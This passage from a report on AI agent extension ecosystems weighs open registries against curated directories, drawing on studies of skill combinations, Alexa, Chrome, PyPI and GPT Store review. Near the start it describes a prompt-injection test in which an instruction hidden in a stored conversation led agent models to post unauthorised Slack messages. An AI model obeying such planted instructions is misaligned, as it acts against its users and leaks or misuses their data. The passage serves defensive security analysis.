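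These cases were designed to combine badly, so they do not show how common the problem is among real skills. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined all 211,575 possible pairs of 651 ClawHub skills that looked safe individually. They flagged the 22.25% of pairs whose combined abilities matched a dangerous pattern, such as reading files and contacting the internet. Human review suggested that only about 18% of the pattern matches were real risks, so the researchers estimate that about 4% of all pairs are risky.

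At that rate, someone who installed ten of these skills at random would have 45 pairs and should expect about two risky ones. A risky pair can cause harm only if the model uses it. Given the same direct request to download and run a file, Claude Haiku 4.5 at least downloaded it in all 39 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused.

Gandhi and colleagues used a stricter test and found far fewer problems. They looked for evidence that data could pass from one skill to another and do harm, then built a working attack for each case. Among the roughly 1.26 million possible pairs of 1,587 skills from popular code repositories, they confirmed two dangerous pairs. Their scanner may have missed others, so the true rate is probably between theirs and the 4% estimate.

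One of the two combined the sign-in tool with the feed monitor. The other combined a skill that searches old conversations with one that posts on Slack, a workplace chat service. The researchers hid an instruction in a stored conversation. The model GPT-5.2-Codex followed it and posted an unauthorised message in two of 12 runs, and GLM-5 followed it in seven of 12. The scanner had found no problem in any of the four skills when it checked them individually.

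For the Slack pair, the researchers recommended a different Slack skill. The original sent messages through general shell commands, which the user had approved in advance. The replacement uses a separate tool, so the user can require confirmation for Slack messages alone.

The invoice firm therefore has to check everything a member of staff has installed, along with built-in features such as web search, and repeat the check whenever something is added or changed. The software from Wang, Qian and colleagues compares abilities in under a millisecond. But an agent with a dozen useful extensions will almost certainly have all three parts of the trifecta, so the check will raise an alarm for nearly everyone. A more practical remedy is to give the accounts staff a separate role for invoice work, with the invoice connector and nothing that can send data out. Otherwise, a colleague who approves the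 chat connector also gives the read-only invoice agent a way to send data out, without the head of finance's approval.

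## Can an ecosystem stay open without becoming dangerous?

None of the large extension stores that researchers have studied kept out every harmful extension, even when the operator reviewed each submission. The danger of an open ecosystem therefore depends on how many harmful extensions people install and how much each one can reach. Curation reduces the number installed, and containment limits the data each extension can access and the actions it can take.

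### The case for openness

Many useful tools don't belong in a public catalogue. A firm's own purchasing database might need a connector that only eight people will ever use. The maintainers of the official MCP Registry, who include Tadas Antanavicius of PulseMCP, Toby Padilla of GitHub and Adam Jones of Anthropic, expect companies to keep private lists for such tools. In announcing the registry, Model Context Protocol also argued that users differ in what they need, so each AI product's marketplace should make its own selection from one open list. (Anthropic helps run this open list and also curates its own directory, so one company can hold both positions.)

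Supporters of curation can reply that a product can allow private connections without opening its public catalogue, as Claude and ChatGPT both do. That works for the purchasing database, but less well for a niche tool that strangers might want. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* bar plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to someone else's service. A volunteer who writes a connector for a small accounting program therefore can't list it, even if the program's maker never builds one. The rule has some merit, because an unofficial connector puts someone else the user doesn't know between the user and the service.

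Openness also keeps a single company from deciding which of its competitors reach users. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks for functions that ChatGPT and Codex do not already have built in. If OpenAI added invoice totals to ChatGPT, it would have grounds to refuse an independent invoice connector. OpenAI may well intend the rule only to keep out pointless copies, but developers have to trust the company to apply it that way. App makers interviewed for Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) were already unhappy, partly because ChatGPT's integrations were hard to find.

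Both companies have answers to this worry. OpenAI forbids plugins from telling the model to prefer them over rivals. In April 2026, Anthropic said that listing was free, that developers normally needed no negotiated agreement, and that it recommended no connector over another. It made rare exceptions to its terms for strategic partners it chose. These rules mostly protect outside developers from each other and do little for developers who compete with OpenAI or Anthropic.

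An open registry also lets outsiders search for malicious packages without asking permission. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages*, a 2020 study of the registries PyPI, npm and RubyGems, scanned more than a million packages and found 339 malicious ones. The registries removed 278 after the researchers reported them. Security companies exposed the February 2026 campaign on ClawHub in much the same way. But this scrutiny usually comes after publication, when some people have already installed the package, and outsiders can't inspect the hidden code of a remote connector.

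The argument from user choice is harder to settle. Someone who connects an empty mailbox can reasonably accept a risk that a directory serving millions would refuse. But an accountant who connects a mailbox full of clients' invoices also accepts the risk on the clients' behalf.

### The case for curation

The main argument for curation is that most users cannot judge an extension themselves. They would need to know programming to understand an invoice skill's scripts, and only the company that runs a remote connector can read its code. A reviewer can check an extension once for everyone. *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (2024) argues that OpenAI, as the platform, is responsible for its ecosystem's security and should assess every third-party service that connects to it. OpenAI's guidelines describe its plugin ecosystem as "built on trust".

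The best reply is that reviewers cannot read a remote connector's code either. They have more time and expertise than users, but that might not help them catch the invoice connector that secretly copies mail.

A single bad listing can reach many people before anyone notices. *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022) reports that npm's staff quickly removed malicious versions of two popular packages, eslint-scope and event-stream, once someone detected them, but people had already installed them several million times. The paper suggests that npm may need both to stop malicious packages before publication and to limit what an installed package can do. Supporters of openness can accept limits on installed packages without accepting screening before publication.

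Warnings shift the work of checking tools to the people least able to do it. Anthropic advises anyone using a third-party connector to review the permission scopes it requests and to watch for unexpected changes in how its tools behave. A company's security team can do that, but someone adding up household bills probably can't. An open ecosystem could use safer defaults instead, such as starting every unreviewed connector with read-only access.

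### Alexa skills

Alexa skills are voice apps for Amazon's assistant. Despite the name, they are more like remote connectors than agent skills, because their code runs on the developer's server. Amazon certified each one before listing it, but the developer could then change the code without another review.

In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, Cheng, Wilson and colleagues tested this process between April 2019 and July 2020. They submitted 234 Alexa skills that deliberately broke Amazon's rules, for example by collecting children's names without a privacy policy. Amazon certified 193 on the first attempt and eventually all 234. The team also submitted 381 rule-breaking apps for Google's assistant, and Google certified 148. The researchers removed the violations after certification to avoid harming anyone.

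Some of the failures had little to do with hidden code. The team submitted 20 rule-breaking skills from one account within ten minutes, and Amazon approved all of them the same day. The tester of a children's skill entered full names when it asked for them, then certified it anyway. Amazon later said it had added more checks, and Google said it would keep improving its process.

Google rejected 61% of the apps even though their code was hidden from it too, so careful review does help. Certification also corrects some honest mistakes. *SkillScanner* (2023) reports that 14 of 93 skills had a missing privacy policy or an invalid name in the code the researchers analysed, but not in the versions that Amazon published.

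*When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) argues that silent code changes make certification effectively voluntary. It also describes a skill, "Praise Me", that still asked for personal data more than two years after researchers reported it. Agent directories that let developers change a live server have the same problem, so they need to retest listed connectors and act on reports.

Yet weak certification did not lead to every kind of abuse. Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues analysed 90,194 Alexa skills and showed that a developer could publish under any company's name. They also looked at skills whose names sound like those of other skills, and found no substantial abuse of this trick. One possible reason is that a thief could gain much less from an Alexa skill than from a computer full of passwords. If so, weak review would be more dangerous for agents than the Alexa record suggests.

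### Browser extensions

Browser extensions are a better test of review, because Google can inspect the code of every extension in the Chrome Web Store. Google's policies require developers to request as few permissions as possible, and it can disable malicious extensions that users have already installed.

*Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) collected 366,617 extensions from the Chrome Web Store over four years. By March 2024, 52% of them were gone. Google had removed 79% of those, or about 41% of the whole collection, for breaking its rules. It had labelled 5,647 extensions as malware, 1.5% of the collection, so most violations were less serious.

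The store still contained 17,021 extensions that closely resembled ones Google had already removed. Resemblance doesn't prove a violation, and the researchers manually confirmed 180 before reporting them. But Google could have compared each new submission with those it had removed, and apparently did not do this well. It often took months or years to remove an extension that broke the rules. A directory of tools for agents could keep a record of the tools it has rejected and compare new submissions with them.

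Counting installations makes the problem look much bigger than counting extensions. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) estimates that extensions with malware, policy violations or vulnerable code affected almost 350 million users. TechSpot reports that malware accounted for 280 million of those, and that extensions with malware stayed in the store for 380 days on average. Techzine's *‘Substantial risk of malicious extensions in Chrome Web Store’* reports Google's response that less than 1% of extensions contain malware. Both claims could be true if a small number of malicious extensions were very popular.

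Popularity and a clean record can also make an extension a better target. ThaiCERT's *Warning for Chrome and Edge Users* (2025) summarises a Koi report on the group ShadyPanda, whose browser extensions had more than 4.3 million installations. The group let the extensions work normally to build an audience, then pushed malicious updates in mid-2024. Google had previously validated one of them, Clean Master, as safe.

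In another case, reported by The Hacker News (2026), an extension with Google's "Featured" badge changed owners, and the new owner sent a malicious update to every existing user. Agent directories should probably review a tool again when its owner changes, even if the tool stays the same.

### Package registries

PyPI, the main registry for Python code, lets anyone upload a package. *CHASE* (2026) reports that it holds nearly 640,000 packages, far more than any of the agent directories could review by hand. This openness let a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials stay on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads.

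An open registry still has to pay for moderation, often with little money. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2023) reports that PyPI once had a single person on call to handle a weekend rush of malware. In March 2024, a flood of packages with names similar to those of popular ones forced PyPI to suspend new uploads for everyone. A registry that cannot afford enough moderation may therefore have to close temporarily, which also stops honest developers from publishing fixes.

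Removing a package from the main registry may leave copies elsewhere. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found that more than 72% of reported malicious packages stayed on mirrors (copies of PyPI run by others) long after they were discovered. MCP subregistries also copy a central list, so the MCP Registry's operators would need to make sure deletions reach them quickly and reliably.

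The 339 malicious packages found in 2020 were only about 0.03% of those scanned, although the scan may have missed others. Package registries give reason to hope that an open ecosystem can be reasonably safe, but their users are mostly programmers. A person who adds an invoice connector to a chat assistant is much less likely to notice a suspicious name or read the code.

### ChatGPT plugins and the GPT Store

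OpenAI reviewed every ChatGPT plugin in 2023 and tightly limited what each could do. *LLM Platform Security* (2023) used these plugins to catalogue possible attacks. According to Koc and colleagues' summary, the concerns arose largely because strangers wrote the plugins and the model relied on the plugins' plain-language descriptions. The catalogue does not show how often OpenAI's reviewers missed a possible attack. It is clearer that tight control protected a system with little demand, since few people built or used the plugins.

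The GPT Store was much larger, and some of its GPTs had "Actions" that connected to outside services. OpenAI's policies banned Actions from collecting passwords, but *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions and found several that did. Nearly half of the Actions collected five or more kinds of data, and only 5.8% clearly disclosed what they collected. Enforcing a rule about data therefore requires checking what data each tool requests. OpenAI's current reviewers do part of this when they compare a plugin's responses with its privacy policy.

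*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) manually found eight services that broke OpenAI's policies among 1,000 GPTs, including one for gambling. It also found two GPTs whose usage had grown so fast that the researchers suspected automated manipulation of the rankings. Anthropic and OpenAI both use signs of usefulness to decide which listings in their current directories to promote or review more closely. If fake usage can influence those signs, an attacker could get a harmful connector promoted.

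### Waiting for approval at OpenAI

Review also delays fixes, as developers of ChatGPT apps (the earlier name for plugins) have described in detail. OpenAI opened its directory to submissions in December 2025. By the end of March 2026 the directory had about 300 integrations, and some partner companies complained that approval was slow, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Improve Developer Experience Around Third-Party ChatGPT Apps*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. OpenAI replied that it was still early and that parts of the developer experience needed to improve.

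Developers make more specific complaints in *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. One waited about two and a half months for a first review, in which OpenAI rejected the app, then reversed its decision on appeal. Another had waited almost two months to correct a small visual fault in an app. A third found a bug just after approval, held the app back to protect users, and expected to wait another three months for approval of the fix.

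People with long waits are more likely to post, so these cases are probably worse than average. But an OpenAI staff member apologised and explained that the company had deliberately slowed publication while it rebuilt its systems to handle more submissions. The staff member added that publication should now be much faster and asked developers to report any response that took more than a week. In another thread, staff attributed a later two-week wait to a further rise in submissions.

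Unclear rejections made the delays longer. Replying to OpenAI's *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, one developer described a fourth rejection that did not name the faulty tool. Each attempt took one or two weeks. OpenAI had advised developers to reply to rejection emails for details, but some of these replies bounced because of a configuration error, which OpenAI then fixed.

OpenAI has since removed several of these delays:

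- It shows more errors during submission, so developers can correct them before a reviewer sees the app.
- It no longer requires a new review for changes to a widget, the visual part of an app. According to OpenAI's *Widget updates no longer require an update submission*, such changes normally appear within hours.
- It stopped requiring a new review for every change to a tool's definition. OpenAI's *Submit plugins* still contained that rule in August 2026, but by November OpenAI had switched to its daily automated scans.

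The developer with the appearance bug would now wait hours instead of months, but a person may never look at the new widget. OpenAI still controls what enters its directory, though it now handles updates more like an open registry does.

Slow review probably harmed business more than security. Most complaints concerned interfaces and descriptions, and developers could already fix code on their own servers without approval. Long waits could still make users less safe if they lead developers to hand out web addresses for custom connectors, which nobody at OpenAI reviews.

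### When is an installation worth the risk?

A simple model helps to compare curation with containment. The expected loss from one installation is

s × D,

where s is the probability that the extension is harmful after any vetting, and D is the damage that its access permits. An installation is worthwhile if its value to the user is greater than this loss.

Suppose that 2% of the extensions on offer are harmful, and that all of them are vetted with the scanner that Gandhi and colleagues built, which caught 95.9% of the harmful skills in one benchmark and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the harmless ones. At those rates, 0.082% of all the extensions would be harmful and pass, and 93.9% would be harmless and pass, so s is about 0.087% for a user who picks one that passed. Suppose also that containment, such as a separate mailbox with a few invoices, cuts the damage by 95%.

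The values and damages below are invented for illustration, and "yes" marks an installation worth making:

| Extension | Value per year | Damage with full access | Expected loss with no controls | With curation | With containment | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency converter with no account access | $20 | $200 | $4 (yes) | $0.17 (yes) | $0.20 (yes) | $0.01 (yes) |
| Invoice connector for a full mailbox | $300 | $50,000 | $1,000 (no) | $44 (yes) | $50 (yes) | $2 (yes) |
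| Connector that can make payments | $1,000 | $2,000,000 | $40,000 (no) | $1,745 (no) | $2,000 (no) | $87 (yes) |

The converter is worth installing from an unreviewed source because it can do little harm. The invoice connector needs only one of the two controls, and the payment connector needs both. A single admission standard for all three would be too strict for the converter or too lax for the payment connector.

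If vetting caught fewer than about 72% of harmful extensions, curation alone would no longer justify the invoice connector. The catch rate could easily be that low for a remote server, because reviewers cannot see its code. Attackers also prefer targets with valuable access, so the share of payment connectors that are harmful could well be above 2%.

Containment also limits the damage from honest extensions. Suppose attackers exploit one in 1,000 honest invoice connectors each year, through a bug or an instruction hidden in an invoice. This adds about $50 to the expected loss with curation alone, more than doubling it, but about $2.50 with containment alone.

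The model can also be used to estimate the cost of delay. If the firm already contains the invoice connector, curation saves $48 by reducing the expected loss from $50 to $2. But a 60-day wait costs $49 of the connector's yearly value, and the chance of wrongly blocking a harmless connector costs another $12 on average. The total cost of $61 is more than curation saves. If the review takes a week, the total cost falls to about $18, and curation is worthwhile.

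An operator has to consider the total loss across users as well as the average loss per user. With both controls, a single user of the payment connector faces an expected loss of $87. But if 100,000 people install it, there is a 0.087% chance that they all lose $100,000 each, for a total of $10 billion. A directory may reasonably refuse such a risk even if each user would accept their own share of it.

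### Who pays and who gets the blame?

There are at least four ways to divide this work:

| Arrangement | Closest example | Who bears the cost | Who gets the blame for a harmful extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed directory: only listed extensions run | ChatGPT plugins of 2023 | The operator pays for review, developers wait, and users go without unlisted tools | Mostly the operator, which approved everything that runs |
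| Labelled tiers, with custom connections allowed | Claude | The operator pays for closer review of some listings, and users check the rest themselves | The operator for the best label, the user for a custom connection, and either for the labels between |
| Open registry with competing curators | The MCP Registry and its subregistries | Each curator pays for its own checks, and the registry's maintainers handle reports | The curator whose list the user chose, or the user who skipped the curators |
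| Neutral screening service that many directories share | VirusTotal, in part | The member directories or a public funder | Unclear, because the service and the directory can each point to the other |

(The last column describes who people would probably hold responsible. Legal liability depends on contracts and national law.)

A closed directory gives its operator the most control, but mistakes in review do more harm to honest developers. If the operator wrongly rejects an invoice connector, or takes three months to approve it, the developer has no other way to reach that product's users. The operator also has the strongest incentive to be slow, because the public will blame it for a theft but may never hear about a useful tool it rejected.

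Labelled tiers with custom connections solve much of that problem, because a rejected developer can still give users an address to connect to. OpenAI also lets users add custom MCP servers to ChatGPT, subject to the rules of their plan and workspace, so users of both big reviewed directories can connect tools that aren't listed. But a label informs users without limiting the damage a tool can do. In Claude, for example, a Community connector can get the same access as a Verified one. If unreviewed connectors started with read-only access to a small part of an account, the tightest limits would apply where the chance of harm was highest. Users would lose some convenience, and many would probably click through to full access, but they would no longer need expertise to make the cautious choice.

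Competition between curators can reward the one that lets through the fewest harmful extensions only if users can tell which one that is. They can't, because hardly any curator publishes an error rate. In the example above, a curator that catches 72% of harmful extensions lets through about seven times as many as one that catches 95.9%, yet their lists would look much the same. Curators are therefore more likely to compete on the size of their lists, which favours weak vetting. Several curators checking the same 10,000 servers also repeat much of each other's work.

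A shared screening service would avoid that duplication. It could also keep a record of what each directory had removed, so that the others could block an attacker who uploaded the same skill to them. But such a service can only check what somebody sends it. When Moreno and colleagues looked up the 5,647 Chrome extensions that Google had labelled as malware, 95% were missing from the records of VirusTotal, the most widely shared scanning service. Another 3% were in its records, but no antivirus engine had flagged them.

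A single shared verdict would also spread each mistake to every member. If the service missed a harmful invoice skill, all the directories would list it, and a false alarm could shut an honest developer out of all of them. Koc and colleagues warn that a registry that relies on one scanner takes on all of that scanner's blind spots. The service could reduce this risk by publishing the separate findings of several scanners, with the evidence, and letting each directory decide. The directories would then share most of the work of scanning, and each would remain answerable for what it listed.
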